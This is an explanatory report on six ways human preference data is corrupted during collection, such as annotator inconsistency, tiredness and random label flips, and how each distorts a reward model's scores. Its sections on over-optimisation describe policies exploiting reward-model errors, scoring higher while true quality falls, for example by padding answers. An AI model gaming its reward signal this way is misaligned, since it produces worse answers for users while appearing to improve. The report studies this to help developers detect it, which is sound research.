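# Six ways human preference data is corrupted during collection, and what each does to a reward model

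## How human comparisons become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgements instead of a written formula for what counts as good. It is best known for its use in chatbots. A developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, collects human choices between pairs of its answers, and uses those choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026) describes these three stages as the basic pipeline and credits RLHF with much of ChatGPT's success.

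Developers use comparisons because many qualities, such as what makes one poem better than another, are hard to define in a way a program could check. People can usually pick the better of two answers even when they could not have written either, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject. The reward model learns what people want only from these comparisons, so a fault in the recorded choices can pass into its scores and from there into the language model.

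### Collecting the comparisons

Collection begins with prompts. Annotators, the people a developer pays or asks to compare answers, may write them during a conversation, or the developer may supply them. A language model then generates two or more answers to each prompt. Developers prefer answers from the model they are training or a closely related one, because every model has its own habits of phrasing and a reward model is more reliable on the kind of text it has already seen. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert treats this match as important but acknowledges that there is little public documentation for it.

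The annotator next sees two answers side by side and picks one. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, for example on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, which rules out a tie because the number of points is even. Developers usually discard this detail before training and store only the prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" answer. This record is the preference label, and it is the same whether the annotator was certain or nearly guessing. "Chosen" means only that the annotator judged the answer better than the one alternative shown, and both answers may be wrong.

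Most large developers buy preference labels from specialist vendors. They first agree with the vendor on long instructions covering priorities and difficult cases. The labels then arrive in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of around $500,000, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. Little of this is public. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released all of its human preference data along with the collection methods. The largest recent public datasets come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. Outsiders who study faults in preference data must rely on a few public datasets and on simulations.

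Human comparisons are no longer the only source of training signal. In mathematics and coding, developers can often check answers automatically and train on the results. Elsewhere, AI judges produce many of the labels. Lambert's 2026 figures put the cost of an AI label at less than a cent and a human label at a dollar or more. Developers still use human labels where no automatic check exists, above all for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify, and some pipelines send difficult cases to people and the rest to an AI judge. AI judges also rely on human data. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), for example, trains a judge to score each answer against a written list of criteria, and uses pairwise preference labels to align the judge's scores with the human ordering. Researchers also measure judges by their agreement with people, though *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats human labels as a noisy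 target rather than as the truth.

Lambert's chapter on collection lists several biases in human labels, including preferences for long answers and for answers that agree with the user. Lambert also offers a rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, and that AI feedback has the reverse. Given the biases in that chapter, "low bias" looks too generous a description of human data.

### From choices to scores

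To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring answer i to answer j depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(i over j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

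The logistic function σ equals one half when the two rewards are equal and rises towards 1 as their difference, the reward gap, grows.

Suppose a factual prompt has four answers. A is correct and short, B is correct but made long by padding, C is wrong and short, and D is wrong and long. The true reward is 2 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 1 if the answer is long, so A is worth 2, B 1, C 0 and D −1. The Bradley–Terry formula uses these rewards to calculate the probability that one answer is chosen over another.

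| Pair | True reward gap | Chance that the annotator picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 73% |
| C against D | 1 | 73% |
| A against C | 2 | 88% |
| B against D | 2 | 88% |
| A against D | 3 | 95% |

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for each answer. For every stored pair, training adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

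loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the network gives both answers the same score, the loss is 0.69. The loss drops to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Each label pushes the gap between the scores (chosen minus rejected) upward with a strength of 1 − σ(gap), so a label that contradicts the network's scores changes the network much more than one it already predicts with confidence.

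Suppose 1,000 annotators compare A with B, and 731 choose A. The opposing pushes balance when σ(gap) equals 0.731, the share who chose A. Solving for the gap gives log(0.731/0.269), which is 1.0, the true value. The 269 choices of B help determine this gap. If all 1,000 annotators had chosen A, the loss would keep falling however wide the gap grew, and nothing in the data would distinguish a mild preference from an overwhelming one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) met this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which used a simulation where the better answer won every comparison. Because their labels carried no information about how close each comparison was, they rescaled the scores afterwards.

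Real datasets seldom hold a thousand labels for one pair, so the reward model has to pool evidence across prompts. It learns, for instance, that annotators tend to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones and concise answers to padded ones. This lets it score answers that no annotator has seen, but it also means that a mistake about one feature affects the score of every answer with that feature.

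The comparison data determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to all four rewards in the example leaves every probability in the table unchanged, so a score has meaning only relative to another score for the same prompt. For this reason, Gao and colleagues had to shift each reward model's scores so that the starting model's answers averaged zero before they could compare the reward models.

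The formula also implies a limit on pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, which is the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher. A reward model that gave the four answers their true rewards would still disagree with 27% of the labels on A against B, and its average accuracy over the six pairs would be 82%. Accuracy well below 100% therefore does not prove that a reward model is bad. All of this assumes that people choose according to the formula. When they do not, the meaning of the fitted scores depends on which pairs the annotators compared.

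### Training against the scores

Once the reward model exists, the developer uses it to steer a language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy. In reinforcement learning the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Most implementations subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

training reward = reward-model score − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

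KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when the two are identical. The number λ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

Best-of-N selection is simpler and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The resulting KL divergence follows a known formula, log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 for N = 100. Researchers like the method partly because they can increase the optimization pressure by a known amount and observe the effect.

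Small errors grow under this pressure because selection favors the highest score, which an answer can get by being good or by being overrated. In the four-answer example, suppose the policy writes A, B and C 33% of the time each and D only 1% of the time. The reward model scores A, B and C correctly but gives D a score of 2.5, when its true reward is −1. Only about 3% of pairs of unlike answers include D, so the error would barely lower measured pairwise accuracy, but best-of-N selection can still pick D because of its inflated score.

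| N | Prompts on which D wins | Average reward-model score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 7% | 1.98 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.03 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.32 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | almost all | 2.50 | −1.00 |

When the highest-scoring answer is selected from up to about seven, the selection mostly replaces C and B with A, and true quality improves. With more answers, the rare overrated answer turns up too often, so the score keeps rising while true quality collapses. Over-optimisation means pushing a policy towards high reward-model scores until true quality levels off or falls.

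Gao and colleagues measured the effect in trained networks, using a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators to avoid the cost of human labels. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. They held back a tenth for testing and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection. For best-of-N, the curve fitted the formula gold reward = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α is the initial rate of gain and β governs the decline. They settled on the formula using runs with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the outcome at N = 60,000. More data and larger reward models both improved gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000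 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues also explained why the kind of error matters. If a reward model's score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high score selects partly for true quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. When the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, 80% of the apparent gain is real. Such noise makes the gain look larger than it is, but it never lowers true quality. They attribute declines mainly to scores that stop tracking quality once the policy's answers no longer resemble the training pairs. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a policy strongly optimized for its score will keep adding words long after they stop helping.

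These results came from labels with no human error, because a network supplied them and always marked the better answer as preferred. The decline occurred because the small models copied the large one imperfectly. Gao and colleagues name another source of over-optimisation as the main limitation of their study: the labels may not match what people actually want. Errors in collection belong to this second source and add to the first.

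Collecting more labels reduces even the first problem only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the simulation with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that the largest attainable gain grows with the square root of the smaller of two quantities: the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the KL divergence that the developer allows. Their experiments confirmed the dependence on data. Taken at face value, the law implies that a 500-fold increase in comparisons, the full range of the study, raises the largest attainable gain by only about 40%.

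The same pattern held when Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them. That is a lot of noise, but it is exactly the kind that the training loss assumes. The result does not show what happens with other kinds of error.

### What counts as corruption

Preference data is corrupted when it differs, systematically or randomly, from what a reward model needs to recover the true reward gaps. The 27% of choices that favour B over A are not corruption, because the model could not recover the gap of 1 without them. Carelessness that lowered the share choosing A from 73% to 65% would be corruption, because the reward model would learn a gap of 0.62. Deleting close calls to clean the dataset would also be corruption if it raised the share to 90%, because the learned gap would then be 2.2. A label flip, which is a recorded choice that reverses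 the annotator's actual preference, does harm by adding to the variation that the formula already allows for.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the usual pipeline takes three things for granted: that the annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling many annotators recovers the signal when they disagree. Each can fail, and so can the choice of what to compare, which the developer makes before any annotator is involved. Sorting the faults by where they enter gives six kinds:

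1. Inconsistency enters at the single choice, when an annotator who meets the same pair twice gives different answers more often than the true gap would produce.
2. Tiredness enters over the course of a session or a project, as the annotator's care or standards change.
3. Shortcut cues enter through the annotator's criterion, when a surface feature such as length takes the place of a judgement of quality.
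4. Hidden errors enter through what the annotator is able to know, because finding the fault would take knowledge, time or information that the annotator lacks.
5. Merged disagreement enters at the pooling of labels, where contested pairs, on which careful people disagree because they want different things, end up under a single score.
6. Selection of pairs enters before anyone chooses anything, and it can leave the true gaps out of reach even if every label is honest.

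The six kinds of corruption in this report are one useful division among several. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four categories by how much preference lies behind them: answers given with no opinion, opinions made up on the spot, responses that reflect a faulty task, and genuine preferences. They do not claim that these categories cover everything. Yeh and colleagues list six sources of their own. This report's six kinds overlap in practice. For example, a tired annotator is more likely to judge responses by length, and a hidden error can look like a difference of taste. The six do not include deliberately planted false labels, because those are attacks on the data and not faults in its collection.

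## Annotators who answer the same question inconsistently

An annotator is inconsistent if they judge the same pair of answers differently when the prompt and instructions are unchanged and they have learned nothing relevant in between. This is separate from disagreement between annotators, since two people can repeat all their own choices and still disagree about every pair because one likes brevity and the other likes detail. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a comparable case. Annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, and after a long delay they rated some of the pairs again with the answers in reverse order. They largely repeated their own ratings but agreed much less with one another. For similarity of meaning, agreement between annotators was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement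 and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Researchers can seldom make this check on preference data because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the same person rarely judges the same output twice. With only one label per pair, researchers can't distinguish one annotator's inconsistency from disagreement between annotators.

Some inconsistency is harmless because the Bradley–Terry model already allows for it. If an annotator picks the better answer with probability p each time, the chance of giving the same verdict twice is p² + (1 − p)². In the four-answer example from the previous section, this is 61% for A (correct and short) against B (correct but padded), 79% for A against C (wrong and short) and 91% for A against D (wrong and long). An annotator who changes their verdict on A against B four times in ten may be behaving exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

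### Slips and missing preferences

Annotators sometimes flip a label by accident, because they misread an answer or click the wrong button. Other times they have no settled preference but answer anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and trace the idea to survey research by Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly.

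People can also form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A chatbot gave a neutral reply when asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, and one person scored that reply 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the person may have noticed a different quality each time.

Repeating the question has a different effect for each of these causes. It will usually expose a slip, since most of the answers will match the annotator's real preference. If the annotator has no preference, further answers will only drift towards an even split. If the annotator picks A three times out of four as different considerations come to mind, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a reward model can often treat this as a weak preference for A.

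In ordinary annotation work, an interface with two buttons forces annotators to pick one answer even if both seem equally good, so they may answer the same question differently each time. This need not mislead the reward model. If the two answers really are equal, the Bradley–Terry formula implies an even split, and annotators who choose at random produce one. The reward model then correctly learns a reward gap of zero, although it needs many labels to do so.

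When annotators find two answers equally good, their choices can bias the reward model if something other than chance decides them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. A developer can cancel out a position bias by randomising which answer appears on the right, but this doesn't remove a bias towards longer answers, because an answer's length is the same wherever it appears. If annotators broke ties in favour of the longer answer four times out of five, the reward model would learn to score it about 1.4 higher than a shorter answer of equal quality.

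A forced choice between two bad answers also hides the fact that the annotator would have rejected both.

### How often people contradict themselves

The most direct evidence comes from a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one that drew on stored facts about them and one that did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" (74%) and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (59%).

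Slips alone could produce the 68%. If each person had a fixed preference and recorded the wrong answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, two verdicts would match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is 0.68. But annotators who made no slips and followed the Bradley–Terry formula on pairs with a true gap of 1.4 would produce the same figure, so a retest rate alone cannot separate slips from close calls. A quarter of the "much better" verdicts had changed three days later, which is some evidence that close calls are not the whole explanation. Some of these people may have moved to "about the same", which the interface allowed and which was counted as a change. With ten people and 75 pairs, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance.

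Ghafouri and colleagues worked on a larger scale, searching existing datasets for cases where one person had judged nearly the same thing twice. In one of these datasets, PRISM, people talk to language models and score the answers on a 100-point scale. The researchers matched prompts by text similarity and called two scores inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. Of 683 matched pairs in PRISM, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent.

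That figure is a poor estimate of inconsistency as defined here, because the cases were matched by prompt and many had different answers, which annotators can properly score differently. Of the 136 cases, 65 had the same prompt and the same answer, and 44 of those also came from the same model. An appendix reports a rate of 54.9% for a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed the exact repeats only where the scores differed, and they acknowledge that their analysis cannot give a base rate.

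In the 44 exact repeats, an annotator's scores for the same exchange differed by 35 points on average. One annotator scored an exchange in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot and one as a genuine but unsettled view. The remaining four looked like confusion or inattention. In one of them, a model had repeated the user's words, and the annotator scored the reply 1 one time and 47 another. The researchers classified the cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so the proportions are rough. The annotators were also scoring answers, not choosing between two, and someone who uses a 100-point scale erratically might still choose consistently between a good answer and a bad one.

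A second dataset, PluriHarms, was used to test how inconsistency affects pooled judgements. Its 100 annotators rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words, yet 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Those two versions may not have been equivalent, though, since annotators as a group rated the first 15 points higher.

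When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. Far fewer verdicts should have changed if the inconsistency had been evenly balanced noise, but the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is also unclear which majority was right, and Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether filtering improves a reward model. Developers could not easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance, because demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

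### Choice blindness

A person may also fail to notice when someone else changes their answer, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, and most people then explained a choice they had not made.

Wu adapted the method to preference labels. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. After some choices, they saw a new page with one answer, presented as the one they had picked, and were asked to explain their choice. For four of the 20 pairs, this was the answer they had rejected. Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people noticed none.

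One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this second answer for "specific and accurate information".

The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because someone could miss a swap and still make the same choice every time. Participants chose before the swap, on a normal screen with both answers visible, and Wu did not ask them to choose again. Their written reasons also suggest that many remembered something of their choice. In 69 of the 200 cases the reason fitted the answer the person had originally picked, in 42 it clearly drew on the swapped answer, and in 71 it was too vague to trace to either. The page also hid the rejected answer, whereas professional annotation tools often keep both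 on screen, which should make a swap easier to catch.

The experiment is better evidence about quality checks. Some developers ask annotators to explain their choices, hoping that a sensible reason confirms the label. Here, reasons given after an undetected swap did not differ in length or timing from genuine ones. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the label records what the person preferred, and annotators cannot be relied on to notice if a software fault reverses their stored choices.

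### What random flips do to the scores

Suppose that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, but that a fraction e of the recorded labels then flip at random. An answer that would have won with probability p now wins either because it won and the label stayed the same, or because it lost and the label flipped:

observed probability = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

The reward model can't distinguish flipped labels from correct ones, so it fits the observed probability. With e = 0.2 and a true gap of 2, the better answer wins 73% of comparisons instead of 88%. The gap that matches 73% is log(0.728/0.272), or 0.99, so the reward model learns about half the true gap. A true gap of 1 becomes 0.57. Even an infinitely better answer would win only 80% of the recorded comparisons, so no pair compared directly can yield a gap above log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

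As long as the error rate e is below one half, the better answer still wins more than half the time, so the order of the answers is preserved. At exactly one half the labels carry no information about which answer is better, and above one half they favor the worse answer.

The gaps shrink unevenly, however, so rescaling the scores cannot correct them. The true reward gap from A to C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, but the shrunken gaps don't add up this way. The labels imply a gap of 0.57 from A to B and another 0.57 from B to C, for a total of 1.14, but the direct comparison of A with C implies 0.99. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot match all three gaps. The last column of the table shows the best fit when annotators compare all six pairs equally often.

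| Pair | True gap | Better answer wins, no flips | Better answer wins, 20% flips | Gap implied by this pair alone | Gap between fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| B against C | 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| C against D | 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| A against C | 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| B against D | 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 | 0.95 |
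| A against D | 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 | 1.41 |

The estimates of the three equal steps from A to D are no longer equal. The estimated gap between A and D also depends on which pairs the developer chose. Comparing only A with D would give 1.22, all six pairs give 1.41, and comparing only neighbouring answers would give 1.71. Without flips, all three designs would recover the true value of 3.

Compressing large reward gaps can change what a policy learns, even when the answers are still ranked correctly. Suppose one policy always gives an answer 1 point worse than the best, while another gives the best answer 80% of the time and an answer 6 points worse the other 20%. On the true rewards, the first policy falls short of the best answer by 1 point on average and the second by 1.2, so the first is better. If the reward model learns each gap from direct comparisons with 20% of the labels flipped,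 the 1-point gap shrinks to 0.57 and the 6-point gap to 1.38. The average shortfalls become 0.57 and 0.28, so reinforcement learning, which maximises the average score, would now favour the second policy.

Flips also make each label less informative. To establish which of two answers is better when the true gap between them is 1, a developer needs about 3 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20% as with no flips, about 8 times as many at 30% and about 32 times as many at 40%. Random noise can therefore seem harmless over a wide range of flip rates, then greatly increase the number of labels needed.

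### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Wu tested the effect on trained networks by flipping 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF. Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion), several times each from different random starting points, and tested them all on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs. The main measure was the margin, the average reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers. According to fitted curves, the margin halves when 16% of labels are flipped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma-2.

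Pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%, before dropping 17.4 points to chance level at 50%. A developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss a flip rate of 10% or 20%.

DeBERTa's result is close to what the formula gives, since a flip rate of 16% would halve a true gap of a little under 3. Under the same formula, a flip rate of 25% should at least halve every gap, but Gemma kept half its margin up to a flip rate of 33%. Its margins must therefore also reflect something else, perhaps how far a single pass through the data moved its scores. Two networks and one dataset are too few to conclude that larger reward models resist flips better.

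The added flips came on top of errors already in the dataset. Wu estimates the original error rate at 10–15%, because Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators on only about 63% of pairs. That estimate may be too low. If researchers and annotators shared the same preferences and each flipped them independently at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%. Real differences of opinion between them would lower that figure.

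Wu also tested whether it matters which labels are flipped. One set of models trained on data with the labels reversed for the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, and another on data with the labels reversed for the 30% with the largest. After the small-margin pairs were reversed, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the version trained on clean labels, compared with 23% after the large-margin pairs were reversed and 20% after random flips at the same overall rate. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do far more damage, which would be worrying because people are least consistent on those pairs.

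The experiment does not quite support that conclusion, because it reversed every label among the close pairs, which trains the model on consistently wrong preferences. An annotator who wavers on a close pair gives labels that split almost evenly, and little is lost if the true chance of preferring one response was only 55%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports a more realistic comparison between flipping labels at random and drawing them from a Bradley–Terry formula, which puts most of the errors on close pairs. At the same overall error rate, the two did similar harm.

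Wu's reward models also relied more on length as more labels were flipped. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. Random flips cannot create a preference for long answers, but they weaken the evidence about everything else, so a preference the network already has can affect the score more. With half the labels flipped, the network could learn nothing from them, but it still tended to rank longer answers higher. The rank correlation, which ignores the size of the differences, was 0.39, although the ordinary correlation fell back to 0.15 as the scores bunched together.

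Finally, Wu used the reward models for best-of-N selection, with up to 64 candidate answers for each of 200 prompts, and treated the clean reward model's score as the measure of true quality. Selection with clean labels raised this score by 0.335, and the gain shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, reaching about zero at 50%. The clean condition had an advantage because the same kind of model both selected and graded the answers. A reward model trained on 50% flips could hardly have been expected to help. Every reward model's own score kept rising with N, even when the model was trained on pure noise, so a rising score is not evidence that the labels were sound.

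### Why reward models can seem to tolerate noise

Results from other experiments are more reassuring. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Gao, Alon and Metzler trained policies directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model, and compared their answers with those of the starting model. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained policy still won more than half of its comparisons.

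More recent results are consistent with this. Aouad and colleagues' scaling law held up under Bradley–Terry noise, but it fitted noisy labels slightly less closely than clean ones. They suggest that noisy labels need more comparisons before the errors average out. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a seven-level scale, from −3 ("significantly worse") to +3 ("significantly better"), and replaced some of the labels with random ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, was 84% with clean labels. It fell to 80%, 76% and 72% when they replaced 25%, 50% and 75% of the labels, and to 53% when they replaced all of them.

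Those replacement rates overstate how corrupted the labels were. A random choice among seven levels favors the wrong response only three times in seven and is neutral once in seven, so replacing 75% of the labels flips only about 32% of them. Measured by the share of labels flipped, these results cover much the same range as the others.

These results are compatible with Wu's findings because the experiments measured different things. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, and with enough data, a model still learns the correct order if fewer than half the labels are flipped. The margin depends on how far apart the scores are, and even a low flip rate shrinks that gap. Shen and colleagues observed both effects in the same models. As flips increased, accuracy held up while the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. On one dataset, this made the probabilities better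 calibrated, because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

The effect of the shrinkage depends on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the candidates, so it should be little affected until flips are frequent enough, or data scarce enough, to scramble the ranking. In reinforcement learning, halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drift, so the policy learns less from the reward model. The developer can offset this by lowering the penalty, but that will not restore the lost difference in score between a poor answer and a disastrous one.

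All of these experiments flipped or redrew labels regardless of the answers' content. This is the mildest form of inconsistency, because the errors cancel over many pairs. The annotators in PluriHarms were inconsistent more in one direction than the other, so their errors do not cancel.

### Asking for repeats, ties and degrees

Collecting several labels for the same pair reduces these errors. If an annotator has a clear preference but records it wrongly 20% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is wrong 10% of the time and the majority of five 6%. However, storing only the majority exaggerates the gap on close pairs. If annotators make no slips and the true gap is 1, a majority of three raises the better answer's share of wins from 73% to 82%, and the reward model learns a gap of 1.53. Keeping all the labels avoids this exaggeration but does not reverse the shrinkage from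 flips. With 20% of labels flipped, the learned gap settles on 0.57 instead of 1, however many labels are collected.

Repeats are more useful for measuring the flip rate. Under the formula, verdicts should almost never vary on a pair where one answer is obviously better, so changed verdicts are mostly slips. A developer who has estimated e can solve the flip formula for p, which is the idea behind the noise-corrected losses that some researchers use after collection. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset of the dataset. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which asks people what a robot should do in social situations, repeats the same 20 scenarios for every participant and gives more weight to those who answer them consistently.

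Repeated questions can reveal that an annotator has no stable criterion, but they don't show whether a stable criterion is a good one. This is a weakness of weighting annotators by consistency. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will be almost perfectly consistent and receive a high weight, while someone who thinks hard about difficult pairs may change their mind more often and receive a lower weight.

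A "no preference" button deals with forced choices more directly. When *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offered "about the same", participants chose it in 148 of the 821 judgements that passed quality checks, or 18%. A two-button interface would have recorded all of these as preferences. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), which asks people to compare generated videos, also separates "Tie" from "Cannot Judge". Annotators use the latter when missing content, a playback fault or a lack of visual evidence prevents a reliable comparison. The distinction is useful because only a tie is evidence that the two scores should be close. However, hurried annotators may press either button to avoid reading.

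A developer who collects ties should also train on them, because discarding them removes the evidence that some gaps between answers are small. The standard loss needs a winner and a loser, but the developer can count a tie as half a win for each answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead kept only 291 pairs with a clear preference for training and testing its reward model, because slight preferences had proved unstable. The model's 73% accuracy therefore applies to the easier comparisons and does not measure how it would handle close ones.

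Graded answers, which developers usually discard, let them keep weak preferences in the training data and mark them as weak. Afsharrad and colleagues use these answers by adding thresholds to the Bradley–Terry model. Seven levels need six thresholds, which divide the possible reward gaps into seven bands, from "significantly worse" through "about equal" to "significantly better". The chance that an annotator's answer falls at or below a given level is σ(threshold − gap), and subtracting neighbouring values gives the chance of each level. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the recorded levels as probable as possible. A label of "slightly better" then trains the model towards a small gap, whereas the standard loss would keep pushing the two scores further apart.

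In one comparison, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs on RewardBench from 433 to 282. The average size of the errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50, but that overstates the improvement. The method's training includes a penalty that keeps the thresholds from growing, which also limits the scores, so score gaps in the two models are not directly comparable. The best version of the method had a higher RewardBench average than other ways of using graded labels in three of six combinations of model and dataset.

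Small mistakes in the grade seem to do little harm. Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved every label up or down by one level, except those already at the end of the scale, and average accuracy on RewardBench stayed at about 85%. Such a shift can turn "slightly better" into "about equal", but it cannot reverse a preference. Annotators who are unsure whether an answer is slightly or clearly better can therefore give their best guess without much effect on accuracy, as long as they have the direction right.

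## Tiredness and changes in the annotator over time

Unlike the inconsistency in the previous section, the errors in this section depend on when an annotator gave the label. People may take less care late in a session, apply different standards in the sixth week of a project than in the first, or judge an answer differently because of what they have just read. Suppose one annotator flips 20% of labels all day, while another flips none in the morning and 40% in the afternoon. They make the same number of errors, but the second annotator's errors are all in the pairs labeled that afternoon.

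### When care depends on the subject

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe carelessness with a simple model. An annotator considers each pair with probability h and otherwise tosses a coin. If the better answer would win with probability p under careful judgement, then:

observed probability = hp + (1 − h)/2

This is the flip formula from the previous section with a flip rate of (1 − h)/2, because half of the guesses match the answer the annotator would have chosen with care. Guessing on 40% of pairs therefore has the same effect as flipping 20% of labels at random.

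Liu and colleagues assume that h is the same for every pair. If annotators become less careful during the day but see pairs in random order, this does little harm to the model, because every kind of pair gets the same mix of careful and careless labels and only the average h matters. Ordering the pairs by subject does more harm. Suppose annotators judge coding prompts first, with h = 1, and medical prompts last, with h = 0.4. In both subjects the better answer leads by a true gap of 2, so careful annotators would choose it 88% of the time. In medicine it wins only 0.4 × 0.88 + 0.3, or 65%, of the recorded comparisons, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.63 instead of 2.

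| Order of work | h, coding | h, medicine | Learned gap, coding | Learned gap, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding first, medicine last | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.00 | 0.63 |
| Random order | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

The reward model still scores the better medical answer higher, but it gives quality less than a third as much weight as it does in coding, so other features can determine the ranking. If the model also gave confident-sounding answers a bonus of 1 in both subjects, a confident wrong answer would outscore a cautious correct one in medicine but not in coding.

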